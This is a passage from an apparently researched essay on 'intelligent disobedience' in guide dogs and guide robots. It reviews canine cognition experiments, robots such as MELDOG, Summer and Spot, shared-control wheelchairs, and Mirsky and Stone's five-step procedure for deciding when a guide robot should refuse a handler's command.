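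Gaunet (2008) tested whether guide dogs understand that their owners cannot see them. According to Discover Magazine's *Service dogs don't understand that their owners are blind*, Gaunet filmed guide dogs and pet dogs asking their owners for food that the dogs had previously learned to get but could no longer reach. The guide dogs looked back and forth between the food and their owners as much as the pet dogs did, and Gaunet concluded that guide dogs do not understand that their owners cannot see them.

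The guide dogs differed in one way. Seven of the nine licked their mouths noisily, compared with two of the nine pet dogs, and they did it more often and for longer. A blind owner can hear this, but the guide dogs did not bark, whine or touch their owners more than the pet dogs did, which suggests they had not worked out that they needed to make a sound. Gaunet attributed the licking to incidental learning, meaning that the noise had at some point got a response from the owner and the dog repeated it. Dogs learn most things this way, and it does not require any idea of blindness.

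However, a guide dog's looking at its blind owner is weaker evidence than it seems that the dog doesn't know the owner can't see. People gesture on the telephone even though they know nobody can see them. A guide dog might similarly keep up a habit that usually works on people, having spent its first year or so with sighted volunteers. But guide dogs also behaved like pet dogs in other tests, which counts against this explanation. Gaunet later ran a similar test with 12 guide dogs and 12 pet dogs whose toys were out of reach, and again found no difference. When given the wrong object, the dogs kept "showing" where the toy was but did not try anything more elaborate. In Ittyerah and Gaunet's *The response of guide dogs and pet dogs (canis familiaris) to cues*, owners directed their dogs by pointing, looking or both, and the two groups again responded alike.

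Dogs notice some of the outward signs that a person is paying attention. In other experiments, they preferred to beg from a person whose eyes they could see, and hesitated more when approaching an owner in a blindfold. But guide dogs do not seem to infer from such signs that a particular person never sees anything.

In *人と犬のより良い関係構築に基づく補助犬の新たな普及に関する研究*, a Japanese doctoral dissertation on assistance dogs, Mariko Yamamoto tested whether training can stop a dog from relying on a person's face. She compared 15 Labradors from a guide dog school, all but one still in training, with 14 other Labradors that included pets, rescue dogs and dogs for people with physical disabilities. The school had taught its dogs to obey regardless of where a person was looking. An experimenter stood 2.5 metres from each dog and told it up to three times to sit, while turning the eyes, face or body away in different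 combinations. A television link let the experimenter watch the dog without facing it.

When the experimenter faced them, 14 of the 15 dogs in the guide group sat at the first command. When the experimenter turned eyes and face away but kept the body towards the dog, only six did, and four had still not sat after the third command. Among the 14 other dogs, the number that sat at the first command fell from ten to seven, and again four had not sat after the third. Turning away only the eyes or only the body made no significant difference compared with facing the dog. The two groups did not differ significantly, and dogs with more months of guide training did no better than dogs with fewer.

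The result shows that the dogs kept an ordinary canine habit through months of training in a new skill. It also suggests that a dog may sometimes refuse needlessly, or be slow to obey "forward", because of the way the handler is standing. The experiment did not test whether the dogs knew that anyone was blind, because the experimenter could see and nearly all the dogs had yet to live with a blind person. Sitting on command at a distance is also unlike guiding, where the handler stands beside the dog and holds the harness.

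All of this favours the simpler account, as does the finding that untrained dogs hardly mind moving cars. The evidence does not show that guide dogs are indifferent to their handlers. *The role of trust in binding the perspectives of guide dogs* (Magnus, 2014) cites experiments in which dogs helped their owners without a reward. A dog could well want to help someone without knowing what she can and cannot see. But the case for intelligent disobedience rests on the gap between what the dog perceives and what its handler perceives, and a dog with no idea of what its handler perceives cannot detect that gap. It responds to the car in the same way whether or not she already knows about it, unless her knowing changes something the dog can notice, such as her voice or posture. It was the instructors who designed the lessons who understood that she would usually not know.

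### Who leads, and whom the dog follows

A refusal also requires the dog to take the lead for a moment from someone it normally follows. Infopet's *Co-operative interactions between blind persons and their dogs* summarises a 2001 study by Naderi, Miklósi, Dóka and Csányi of how often this happens in working teams. The researchers filmed 20 British and 14 Hungarian blind owners on walks of about half an hour near their homes, and recorded who began each action. The owners initiated many of the starts, turns, slowdowns and stops, while the dogs were in charge of avoiding things. Neither partner began more than 80 per cent of the actions in any team, and the lead kept passing between them. A dog might begin three or four actions in a row before its owner began one, but long runs were rare.

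This matches the division of labour that the schools teach, and it makes a refusal look less exceptional. A guide dog takes over for a second or two many times on an ordinary walk, whenever it steers round a bin or a pedestrian. Refusing "forward" is more demanding because the dog has to disobey an explicit command. The researchers did not count refusals separately.

They also sent 18 guide dogs with their blind owners and 13 pet dogs with blindfolded owners through an obstacle course. The guide dog teams were faster and made fewer mistakes, but by less than one might expect. The researchers took this as a sign that dogs partly inherit an ability to cooperate with people, and that guide dog training builds on it. But other differences between the groups may have affected the results. Most of the guide dogs were retrievers and nearly all the pets were Belgian shepherds, and a sighted person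 in a blindfold walks differently from someone who is used to being blind. A pet dog that steers around an obstacle may also be protecting itself rather than guiding its owner.

A dog's tendency to cooperate can work against refusal. In *Is your choice my choice?*, Prato Previde, Marshall and Valsecchi (2008) let 54 pet dogs choose between a large and a small portion of food. On their own, the dogs chose the large portion significantly more often. After watching their owners show enthusiasm for the small portion, they chose the large one significantly less often. The dogs could see which plate held more, but some followed their owners anyway. They followed the owner's choice more readily when both portions were small, presumably because they gave up no food by doing so.

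The effect does not depend on loyalty to the owner. In *Are dogs (Canis familiaris) mislead more by their owners than by strangers*, Marshall, Prato Previde Albrisi Colomban and Valsecchi found that a friendly stranger misled dogs as effectively as their owners did. Dogs conformed even when the person favoured a single dry pellet over eight slices of sausage.

A later experiment narrowed down what was misleading the dogs. Marshall-Pescini, Passalacqua and colleagues (2012), in *Do Dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) Make Counterproductive Choices Because They Are Sensitive*, recruited 149 pet dogs and analysed data from 137, in nine groups. When no one influenced them, 73 per cent of the dogs chose six pieces of food over one in at least four of six trials. In some groups, the experimenter then walked up to the single piece and praised it in a friendly voice, looked back and forth between it and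 the dog, or did both. In others, she picked it up and held it near her mouth. Only the dogs that saw her handle the food chose the large portion significantly less often than dogs left to choose alone. Her voice and gaze had a mild effect at most, and only in combination.

A handler at a kerb gives only a spoken command, and in the food experiments words hardly swayed dogs from what they could see unless the person also picked up the food and held it to her mouth. A guide dog's response to "forward" must therefore come mainly from its training, which also taught it when to hold back. The food experiments are better evidence of how dogs behave before training. In minor matters, an untrained dog will sometimes follow a person's behaviour over what it sees. Nobody has tested whether guide dogs do so less.

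### Telling a refusal from a distraction

A handler cannot tell from the handle alone whether her dog has stopped for a car or for food, so she needs other clues. Distractions are common enough to make this a daily problem. In *Interference with the work of guide dogs in public* (2024), a survey of handlers, 78 per cent said that other dogs regularly interfered with theirs, and 36 per cent reported aggressive physical contact. In *Perceived changes to travel habits*, 6 per cent of handlers could not work their dogs where there were many other dogs. One woman avoided roadworks and building sites because her dog lost concentration wherever several men had gathered.

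To work out why a dog has stopped, handlers start with what they know about the place and the dog. A guide dog user in Germany told Magnus that to work well with the dog, you have to "think like a dog", predicting what will catch its attention and giving a command before it gets distracted. Some handlers also bargain with their dogs. Sheila Hocken, a British guide dog owner, planned her shopping so that her dog Emma visited the pet shop first and never missed the butcher's. If a dog stalls on a corner where the handler knows there is a butcher, she has a good explanation other than danger. She has more reason to suspect a car if it stalls at a junction with nothing to eat or sniff.

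This kind of prediction works better with some dogs than others. The handlers in the British interviews valued dogs that behave consistently, whether in harness, on a lead or off duty, and Faunalytics notes that schools do not currently assess this consistency. A handler learns much more from a stall if the dog stalls only for good reasons than if it also stalls for pigeons, children and crisp packets.

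The way the dog moves can also help a handler interpret its behaviour. Stepping backwards is a fairly good sign of a vehicle, since a dog that has smelled food would more likely pull towards it. Jarvis's dog Loki often leads her round puddles and ice, which she finds confusing, but he makes a little movement that she reads as "Yeah, I'm working on it", meaning that they are going round something and will soon be back on course. The pair took time to develop this signal, and a new handler can't rely on anything like it.

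A steady pull on the handle does not guarantee that the dog is working, either. Magnus describes dogs that take their handlers to places that interest the dogs, without any change in behaviour that the handlers notice. She allows that this may be deception, though the handler's inattention would also explain it. The handler then has no stop to interpret, and discovers the distraction only after ending up in the wrong place.

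When these clues run out, the handler has to check for herself. If she finds nothing, she usually learns whether the dog was right only afterwards, by whether a car goes past. Quiet cars make this harder too. Jaxi's handler heard the left-turning car only when it moved off. If it had stayed silent, she would have remembered a dog that froze in the middle of an empty road for no reason, and she might have corrected Jaxi for it the next time. Handlers also never learn of many hazards their dogs miss, because the driver brakes or steers round them. A handler can therefore underestimate or overestimate her dog's reliability, and she has no simple way of finding out which she has done.

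## Guide robots and what they can refuse

Engineers in Japan proposed a robot guide dog in 1975 and included intelligent disobedience in its specification. Tachi and Komoriya's *Guide Dog Robot MELDOG* describes the six-year government project that followed, which began in 1977 at the Mechanical Engineering Laboratory and produced four generations of prototypes. The team divided a guide dog's work into obedience, intelligent disobedience and communication, and started with obedience because dogs learn it first. Guide robots have since become much better at walking and seeing, and some can hold a conversation, but researchers have paid far less attention to making them refuse a "forward" command when a car is in front of them.

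### How MELDOG obeyed and communicated

MELDOG navigated with a map loaded from cassette tape. Tachi, Tanie and colleagues (1985), in *Electrocutaneous Communication in a Guide Dog Robot (MELDOG)*, explain that the map held only the junctions, the distances between them and the directions from one to the next. The map worked as a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, and each junction was a state. When the handler pressed a switch for left, right or straight on, the robot looked up the steering angle and distance needed to reach the next junction.

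Errors build up when a robot steers this way, so the team painted white lines on the road as landmarks. The robot stopped on the line at each junction, corrected its position and waited for the next command, much as a guide dog stops at a kerb. From 1983 it used existing features such as poles and walls instead of the painted lines. A handler who did not know the area could also enter a destination and let the robot choose the route, which most guide dogs cannot do.

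Tachi, Komoriya and colleagues (1980) calculated how far apart the lines could be in *ランドマークとマップを用いる移動機械の誘導法*, a Japanese paper on the second prototype. After following a line, the robot might still be pointing up to 0.01 radians off course, so it could drift sideways by up to a centimetre per metre. Its sensor could find the next line if the robot had drifted by no more than 27.5 cm, so the lines could be up to 27.5 metres apart. The landmarks on the team's test map, a simplified piece of western Tokyo, were 24 metres apart on average. This left little margin, and the calculation assumed a perfectly smooth road.

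The robot also matched its handler's pace, speeding up or slowing down to stay about a metre ahead of her. She wore an ultrasonic transmitter on her belt, and two receivers on the robot located her by triangulation. She had no rigid handle to hold, so she could not feel the robot turn or stop as she would with a dog.

Electrodes on her upper arms replaced the handle. She felt pulses on one arm only when she strayed out of a safe zone behind the robot. On the right arm, 100 pulses a second meant she should step right, and 10 pulses a second meant she should turn her body anticlockwise. The signals left her hearing free for traffic.

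### What MELDOG's disobedience consisted of

In the 1980 paper, intelligent disobedience is a veto that closely follows the guide dog model. When the robot detects an impassable obstacle or danger, it stops despite the handler's command and warns her. She then judges the situation using her cane, her remaining senses and the robot's warning, and chooses what to do next.

By 1985, the specification covered more cases and sometimes gave the robot more to decide:

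| What the robot detects | What it should do | Kind of override |
|---|---|---|
| Something moving towards the handler | Stop, and alert both the handler and the moving object | Veto |
| Something ahead, moving the same way but more slowly | Ask the handler to slow down | None, only a request |
| Something crossing in front | Wait until it has passed | Veto |
| A stationary obstacle with room to pass | Lead the handler around it | None, this is ordinary guiding |
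| A stationary obstacle that blocks the way | Look for another route to the destination | Takeover, if the handler has been choosing the turns |

Tachi and colleagues call all of these responses intelligent disobedience, including steering round a stationary object, which a guide dog does while obeying "forward". The response to a crossing object is most like the dog's refusal at the kerb. It is also the easiest to get wrong, because waiting for an object to pass works for a bicycle already in front of the robot but not for a car that will arrive when the handler is halfway across.

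The published experiments mostly tested other parts of the system. By 1980 the team had built the speed matching and the skin signals, but stopping for obstacles still existed only in the specification. That year's paper added navigation by map. For the outdoor test, the team stuck white tape in a T shape on a badly paved road at the laboratory, and the robot travelled successfully from every end of the T to every other.

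The measurements in the 1985 paper concern the skin signals. The researchers found that for pulses shorter than a millisecond, how strong a pulse feels depends on its energy, so they designed a circuit that held the energy constant when the skin's resistance changed, for example through sweating. They also write that the four prototypes demonstrated the feasibility of the whole method, but neither paper reports how many hazards the robot faced or how often it stopped for them. Without those figures, MELDOG is weak evidence that a robot could refuse reliably, though it is good evidence that engineers could specify refusal forty years ago.

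### Warnings

A machine that disagrees with its user's command can warn her, blend its own steering with hers, or block the movement.

Smart canes detect obstacles with ultrasound or a laser, but they only warn the user, with a sound or vibration. She can still keep walking, which suits someone who already knows about the obstacle, and a false alarm distracts her only for a moment.

A warning works only if the handler notices it, understands it and stops in time. Someone walking at 1.2 metres a second who takes a second to react will travel more than a metre first, which at a kerb could put her in the road. Tachi and colleagues also complained that users had to concentrate so hard on the electronic aids of the time, including the Laser Cane, that they became tired or missed information from their other senses. MELDOG was meant to avoid this by staying silent while the handler was safe.

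### Blending the user's steering with the machine's

Blending is common in powered wheelchairs, whose users may find it hard to steer accurately. In the usual method, the wheelchair takes a weighted average of the user's steering and its own, and sends the result to the motors:

steering = w × (user's steering) + (1 − w) × (machine's steering)

The user's weight, w, often falls near obstacles, so that the machine has more control when a collision is likely. Suppose a wheelchair user steers 30 degrees to the right to enter a doorway, while the machine steers 10 degrees to the left to avoid someone standing nearby. If w is 0.25, the weighted average is zero and the wheelchair goes straight, which matches neither command.

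Jiang, Warnell and Stone (2021), in *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle*, tried to fix this by blending at an earlier stage. Their wheelchair uses the joystick input to estimate where the user wants to be in a few seconds, adjusts that goal to avoid obstacles, and does all the driving itself. It repeats this process about 20 times a second.

1. **Update the direction of the user's goal.** The wheelchair stores an angle θ between the way it is facing and the way the user wants to go, and updates it by the rule θ(new) = θ(old) + K(u)·Δt − ω·Δt. Here u is the joystick position, K converts it into a rate of turn, ω is the wheelchair's own rate of turn and Δt is the time since the last update. If K(u) is 40 degrees a second and the user holds the joystick for half a second, the goal moves round by 20 degrees. The last term subtracts any turning the wheelchair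 has already done, so that the goal is straight ahead once the wheelchair faces it.

2. **Place the goal on the floor.** The wheelchair puts it 2 metres away at angle θ. At 20 degrees, this is about 1.9 metres ahead and 0.7 metres to the side.

3. **Work out which way the goal has been moving.** The wheelchair averages the goals from the last second and compares this average with the previous one. The difference is an arrow that Jiang and colleagues call the inertial force. It stops the goal from jumping about when the user's hand shakes.

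4. **Work out which way is clear.** The wheelchair keeps a map of its surroundings in which places near obstacles have a high cost. A second arrow, the repulsion force, pushes the goal towards places with a lower cost. If the user's goal is inside an obstacle, the wheelchair uses the slope of the cost at the obstacle's edge.

5. **Move the goal.** The wheelchair scales both arrows to length 1, multiplies the repulsion force by 1.1 and adds them together. It then searches along the combined direction, up to a maximum distance, for the point with the lowest cost. That point, after a further optimisation step, becomes the blended goal.

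6. **Drive there.** A motion planner finds a path to the blended goal around any obstacles and sets the speed and turning of the wheels.

When the user steers straight at a wall, the inertial force points towards the wall and the repulsion force points away from it. Equal forces would cancel out, but the multiplier of 1.1 makes the repulsion force slightly stronger. The sum is 0.1 away from the wall, so the goal ends up in front of it. The user can influence where the wheelchair goes, but obstacles have slightly more influence when the two directly conflict.

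Jiang and colleagues tested goal blending with 20 students driving a simulated wheelchair. The students followed a path of red dots through a doorway, first with nothing in the way and then with two people standing nearby. The wheelchair's software had no information about the dots, so the researchers could measure how well it responded to each student by how far the wheelchair strayed from the path. It responded significantly better with goal blending than with the weighted-average method, and the students were more satisfied with goal blending. One student repeatedly failed to get through the cluttered doorway with the weighted average but succeeded on her first attempt with goal blending.

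These students could see the door, the people and the dots, and they disagreed with the machine because steering precisely is difficult. A guide dog's refusal is justified when the dog notices a hazard that its handler has missed. The experiment is therefore good evidence about helping people steer, but it provides little evidence about correcting a command from someone who has not noticed a hazard.

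Blending also works badly at a kerb, where the choice is between going and staying. If the handler's command is to go forward at one metre a second and the robot's command is to stay still, an equal average takes her into the road at half speed. Blending goals instead of speeds could avoid this, but it might move the goal along the pavement to somewhere safer, and a blind handler could then lose her orientation.

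How a machine sets the weights matters too. *CoNav Chair* (2025), a design for another shared-control wheelchair, gives the user more control the more often she steers, because frequent steering suggests she wants to change course. The wheelchair still avoids obstacles, so this is sensible for someone who can see. A handler could override a guide robot designed this way just by repeating "forward".

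### Blocking the movement

A guide robot called Summer, built at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, can block a movement completely. Before designing it, Hwang, Xia and colleagues interviewed five guide dog handlers and three trainers (*System Configuration and Navigation of a Guide Dog Robot*, 2022). They gave the small four-legged robot a rigid handle so that the handler could walk beside it and feel it move. One handler said that she would stop if the dog or rigid handle she was holding stopped.

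Summer separates the floor from everything else in its camera images and builds an overhead map of the ground. It then compares 40 possible paths, from a sharp left turn to a sharp right, and takes the best. The handler can request a turn by pressing a button on the handle, which makes the robot rate paths on that side more favorably. This only influences the choice, so the robot will not turn right into a wall just because she asks it to.

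The emergency stop is separate from this choice. Summer checks a small box on the map directly in front of it and sets its forward speed to zero if too much of the box contains anything other than floor. The stop still works when the path planner mistakenly steers the robot toward an obstacle. Summer also checks a second box on its left, where the handler walks, and steps to the right if the handler does not have enough room.

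The emergency stop is a veto, like a dog's refusal to leave the kerb. Hwang and colleagues tested the robot, Summer, by walking blindfolded with it indoors at 0.7 metres a second. The stopping rule would need to change for the street, because Summer treats everything except floor as an obstacle and would presumably refuse to enter any road, even an empty one. Its cameras were also useful for only two or three metres, a distance that a car at 30 km/h covers in about a third of a second.

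### Spot: stopping for the wrong reasons

Spot is a four-legged industrial robot made by Boston Dynamics, about as tall as a Labrador but twice as long. *See Spot Guide* (Hata, Trikasemsak and colleagues, 2024) tested it as a guide with 20 sighted people and one blind co-designer, who had used guide dogs for 36 years. Each participant gave it four spoken commands through a phone app, followed it along a curved 100-foot route in a library and back, and climbed up and down four steps with it. Everyone completed the tasks. The researchers had planned the route, so the robot only had to deal with obstacles and people along the way.

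In a table comparing Spot with a guide dog, Hata and colleagues list both intelligent disobedience and crossing a street as "possible" for the robot. But they write in their discussion that neither Spot nor any other robot used in this kind of research could detect unknown dangers and react to them beyond its built-in programming. In both cases, "possible" seems to describe what someone might build in future.

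Spot sometimes failed to do what its handler wanted. It is programmed to stay about 20 cm away from anything near its cameras, so it stops in a crowd even when the handler wants to get through. Guide dogs, however, learn to part a crowd on command. The robot's stopping could protect the people around it from injury, but to the handler it is often a needless refusal.

The same feature could make Spot avoid the handler herself. If she drifted into view of its cameras, it treated her as an obstacle and moved away, sometimes erratically. The first version of the handle snapped, and the second was too short to keep her out of view. A longer third version mostly solved the problem when she was walking straight, but she could still end up in front of a camera on turns and stairs. Sighted participants corrected their position when they drifted into view.

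Collision avoidance is a poor substitute for intelligent disobedience, even though both can make a robot stop after the command "forward". Spot measures the distance between its own body and other objects, but a guide has to account for what would happen to the person behind it, who may be taller, wider and slower to stop.

### A guide robot that talks

Researchers at the State University of New York at Binghamton built a robot guide that responded to tugs on its leash, and in 2023 they named intelligent disobedience as future work. *From Woofs to Words* (Hayamizu, DeFazio and colleagues, 2026) describes their next major system, which instead discusses the destination with its handler and then tells her what they are passing.

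If the user says "I'm thirsty", a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, works out that she might want the kitchen or the water fountain. A separate planning program calculates the route to each. For example, the robot might then tell her that the kitchen is three minutes away through one door and the fountain is one minute away with no doors. She chooses one, and the robot announces corridors and doors along the way.

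The researchers explicitly exclude situations in which the robot disobeys a command. The robot can refuse a request only in a much weaker sense, because its software must not agree to go anywhere outside a fixed list of places, such as the lift, the toilet and the conference room. If the language model produces an answer in the wrong format or fails to suggest a valid place, a safeguard replaces the answer with a message that the robot can help only with nearby locations it knows. The system does not consider what might happen to the handler on the way.

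The team recruited seven legally blind people aged 40 to 68, two of whom had used guide dogs. They excluded one who did not meet the vision requirement, and the average ratings are consistent with six people. Each participant asked to go from the entrance of a large office to a conference room and made the trip three times. On one trip the robot said nothing after they set off, on another it described the surroundings, and on the third it also described the planned route. An expert operator steered the robot throughout for safety. The team's website shows a version that steers itself, but they did not test it in this study.

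Participants rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Little speech | Surroundings | Surroundings and route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language interface is useful | 4.33 | 4.67 | 4.83 |
| The robot is more helpful than other aids | 3.50 | 4.00 | 4.33 |
| The robot can guide me safely | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.83 |
| I can communicate with it easily | 4.33 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
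| I would prefer a guide dog for this task | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.67 |

Hayamizu and colleagues interpret the last row as favouring the robot that talked most. But the questionnaire statement was that the participant preferred a guide dog to the robot, so a higher score should count against the robot. Either some participants misread the statement or they liked the dog better after hearing more from the robot. With six participants, one person changing a rating by one point shifts the average by 0.17, which is the entire difference in the safety ratings. Those ratings are also weak evidence of the robot's own judgement, because a person was steering it.

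The team also reports that the software identified the right destination in 94.8 per cent of simulated conversations. Sixteen students supplied 77 pairs of places and reasons for going there, and another language model played the blind user. This is a fair test of whether the software can work out a destination from a need, such as a water fountain for a thirsty person, but it involved no blind people or hazards.

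Speech could still help handlers understand why a guide has stopped. If a robot told its handler that a car was turning across her path, she could wait without wondering whether to say "hup up", or she could tell the robot that she already knew about the obstacle. The Binghamton robot can describe its surroundings, so it has much of the technology needed to explain a refusal, but it would still have to detect the car and stop first.

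### Kerbs and streets in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made more progress on stopping at kerbs. Hwang, Yang and colleagues (*GuideTWSI*, 2026) taught a four-legged robot to recognise truncated domes, the rows of bumps that warn blind pedestrians of a crossing or platform edge. Most existing photographs of tactile paving come from East Asia and show the long bars that mark a path, so the team added about 2,500 pictures taken by a robot in the United States and 15,000 computer-generated ones. In trials at places it had not seen, the robot stopped correctly 96.15 per cent of the time.

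The same researchers watched a handler with 36 years' experience work with a newly trained dog. In 14 approaches, the dog went past the domes five times and stopped too early four times. A handler whose dog had worked for six years got nearly perfect stops. The robot compares well with the new dog, but that was only one team in its first days together, so the experienced dog is the better standard.

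Stopping at the domes is an important part of guiding, but it completes the "forward" command rather than refusing it, as when a dog stops at a kerb. Testing refusal would require a second "forward" command while a car is approaching. Hwang and colleagues report how accurately the robot stopped, but they do not report testing it in that situation.

Hwang and colleagues also review two other robots that people have tried outdoors. The AI Suitcase, a wheeled robot, guided more than 2,200 people in a museum and outside, about a quarter of whom were blind or had low vision. It had trouble with kerbs, tile edges and manholes. RDog, a four-legged robot that guides with force and spoken cues, helped people travel faster and with fewer collisions than a white cane or a smart cane. Both sets of trials measured how well the robots guided people. They conclude that existing robots still don't fully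 address busy road crossings and open platform edges, and that the robots' ability to stop by themselves to protect the user needs more work.

Other projects are improving abilities that a refusing robot would need. *Not an Obstacle for Dog, but a Hazard for Human* (2026) presents a robot that takes account of hazards at the user's body height, as a guide dog must with low branches. *Human-Centered Development of Guide Dog Robots* (2025) is about making a legged robot walk more quietly and steadily, which matters for safety because noisy footsteps would make it harder for the handler to hear traffic. How much of the decision to refuse users would want to hand over is a separate question, although the 18 blind and visually impaired people in Kim, Walker and colleagues' *Understanding Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People* (2025) wanted robots they could customise.

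In some street trials, a human operator watches the route for the robot. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids, describes a video study by Due of blind people walking in a street with either a guide dog or a remotely operated robot dog. Due found that both helped them get about, and that successful navigation depended on traveller and guide working together. Such a trial can show how a blind person responds when a robot stops, but it cannot show whether the robot would have stopped on its own, because the operator may have seen the hazard.

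A robot that refused the command "forward" because of traffic would need to see much further than one that stops at a kerb. Someone walking at 1.2 metres a second takes about six seconds to cross a seven-metre road, and in that time a car at 30 km/h travels about 50 metres. The robot would have to detect the car at that distance and predict whether it would turn, stop or carry on. The camera that finds truncated domes couldn't do this because it points at the ground.

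## A five-step procedure for deciding whether to refuse

In *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, Mirsky and Stone (2021) focus on how a guide robot should decide what to do once it has detected a hazard, such as a car 50 metres away, and leave perception and hardware to others. They challenge researchers to build a service robot that can replace or surpass a guide dog, so that more people can have a guide. Only about 2 per cent of blind people use a guide dog, which costs more than $50,000 to breed, raise, train and place, works for less than ten years and needs daily care. Mirsky and Stone also want the robot to be able to hold its handler back, which a smart cane cannot do, and to make the final decision in specific dangerous situations.

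Mirsky and Stone's procedure starts with a set of standing aims, such as keeping the handler safe. The robot works out what the handler currently wants and how she plans to get it. It then checks whether her plan fits the standing aims and, if it doesn't, decides what to do instead. Mirsky and Stone describe the procedure in words, without an algorithm, and leave some inputs and outputs implicit.

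| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Possible technique | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global objectives | Safety rules, examples of good guiding, the robot's abilities | Standing aims and their priorities | Inverse reinforcement learning | Accuracy, precision and efficiency |
| Local objectives | The handler's words or signals | What she wants now | Language processing and dialogue | The same, plus the handler's impressions |
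| Plan recognition | Her goal, her movements and the street layout | The route she probably has in mind | Plan-recognition software, questions to the handler | Success in new places and in telling rival plans apart |
| Consistency check | Her plan and both sets of objectives | Conflict or no conflict | Predicting the result, talking to the handler | Speed in catching conflicts, and the share resolved without disobedience |
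| Mediation | The conflict and the alternatives | Waiting, another route or a block | Impedance control | Safe, efficient and explainable disobedience |

### "Hop up" with a car coming

In Mirsky and Stone's example, a handler says "hop up" at a crossing because she hasn't noticed an approaching car. Suppose she is on her way to a café across the road, and there is another crossing 30 metres to her right.

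The robot already has its global objectives. Its designers could write some of them as rules, and it could learn how to balance them through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their actions. If experienced guides regularly give up ten seconds to avoid a car, the robot can infer that safety matters more than speed. However, a robot that had learned only from trips on quiet streets might conclude that guides hardly ever need to wait. Mirsky and Stone allow the objectives to include saving the battery and collecting data to improve the robot. A robot that ranked these too highly could refuse a safe route for reasons that don't benefit the handler.

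The local objective is harder to identify, because "hop up" can also mean go closer, pay attention or speed up. It would help if she had mentioned the café when they set out, although people change their minds on the way. The robot could ask her, which a dog can't, but a spoken question might drown out the traffic she is listening for. Mirsky and Stone therefore treat when to ask as a research problem.

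Even if the robot knows about the café, it has to work out whether she plans to cross here or at the other crossing. Plan-recognition software compares what she has done with what she would be likely to do under each plan. Say she uses this crossing on 60 per cent of her trips to the café. If she meant to cross here, there would be a 90 per cent chance that she would stop and face the road. If she were heading for the other crossing, the chance would be 10 per cent. Once she has stopped and faced the road, Bayes' rule gives:

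P(cross here) = (0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.93

The robot can be fairly confident that it has identified the handler's plan, but only if it has considered every likely plan. Mirsky and Stone wrote in 2021 that existing software worked fast enough for real use in closed settings with predefined options. A street is less predictable, and the handler may have stopped for a reason the robot hasn't considered, such as waiting for a friend.

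In the consistency check, the robot predicts what would happen if they crossed. A car 20 metres away at 30 km/h will arrive in 2.4 seconds. By then, someone walking at 1.2 metres a second will be almost three metres into the road, probably in the car's lane. Her plan would get her to the café but conflicts with keeping her safe, so the robot should not carry it out. The robot will refuse needlessly if the driver was about to stop anyway, and it will miss the hazard if it wrongly predicts that the driver will stop.

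The measures Mirsky and Stone propose for this step do not directly count needless refusals. A robot that found a conflict at every kerb would quickly catch all the real ones, so a fair test would need to include plenty of clear roads, for the same reason that a dog's training does.

In the last step, mediation, the robot can wait for the car to pass or take the handler to the other crossing. It should not start walking until it has finished the earlier steps, because the car might arrive first. A safer design would stand still as soon as it detected a car that might hit them and finish reasoning at the kerb.

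### When the robot guesses the wrong plan

If the handler is heading for the other crossing and has only stopped to listen, a robot that mistakenly infers she wants to cross here will refuse to move. The refusal is needless because her actual plan would have kept them both on the pavement.

The opposite mistake is more confusing for her. The robot interprets "hop up" as a command to continue to the other crossing. It detects no conflict, since the car is no danger to people on the pavement, and leads her to the right. She expected to cross and doesn't know why they have turned. The robot has carried out a takeover while trying to obey, and she may lose track of which street she is facing.

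The robot could endanger its user if it infers that she only wants to get closer to the kerb. It might move forward half a step and stop at the edge, and she might take the movement as a sign that the road is clear and step off.

A wrong guess about her goal can also lead the robot to choose a poor alternative after a correct refusal. It might stop for the car, then take her to the other crossing because it assumes she is going to the café. If she is going to a bus stop directly opposite, the detour adds 60 metres to her walk and could make her miss the bus, when she only needed to wait a few seconds.

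The car is equally dangerous whether the handler is going to the café or the bus stop. To refuse correctly, the robot has to understand that "hop up" would take them into the road, but it doesn't seem to need to know her destination. Saying exactly when a guide can do without the destination takes a formal model. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) summarises an older procedure by Briggs and Scheutz that doesn't require guessing the user's plan. The robot checks whether it knows how to carry out the command, is physically able to, can do so now, is obliged to by its role, and would break any rule by doing so. At the crossing, "hop up" passes the first four tests and fails the last, assuming that the rules include one about safety. Recognising the handler's plan is most useful after the robot has refused, when it has to find another way to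 get her where she is going.

### From waiting to blocking

Waiting is the mildest form of mediation. It works at a crossing because the car will soon be gone. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026), a later formal model, excludes such cases by assuming that whether an action is safe or harmful never changes.

The robot could also talk to the handler. The 2021 procedure includes this in the consistency check, for plans that won't get her what she wants, such as a route that leads away from the café. If the robot points this out and she changes her plan, it doesn't need to disobey. A plan that conflicts with a strict global objective, such as keeping her safe from a car, goes straight to mediation. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) restates the five steps and lists asking for clarification as a form of mediation, alongside proposing another plan and overriding the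 command. This version suits the crossing better, because the robot can stay on the kerb, tell her about the car and ask what she wants to do.

If waiting won't help, perhaps because lorries are blocking the crossing, the robot can find another route. Mirsky and Stone describe guiding the handler to a different crossing. Doing this without asking would be a takeover, and the handler could lose her orientation, which is why guide dogs are supposed to wait for a command before turning at a barrier. A robot that can talk should suggest the other crossing and let her decide.

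*R-HTN* (2026) describes planning software that does something similar. The software has standing directives, and when a user's command would break one, it changes its plan while still trying to achieve what the user intended. A law-abiding game character, for example, should not steal an item just because the user told it to. The paper compares this to a guide dog waiting until it is safe to cross. A guide robot has a harder job, because it first has to work out from its sensors whether the command would put anyone in danger.

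The robot may have to block the handler if she keeps pressing forward. Mirsky and Stone suggest impedance control, which adjusts how strongly a robot resists when someone pushes it. In its simplest form, the robot behaves like a spring:

force = stiffness × distance pushed

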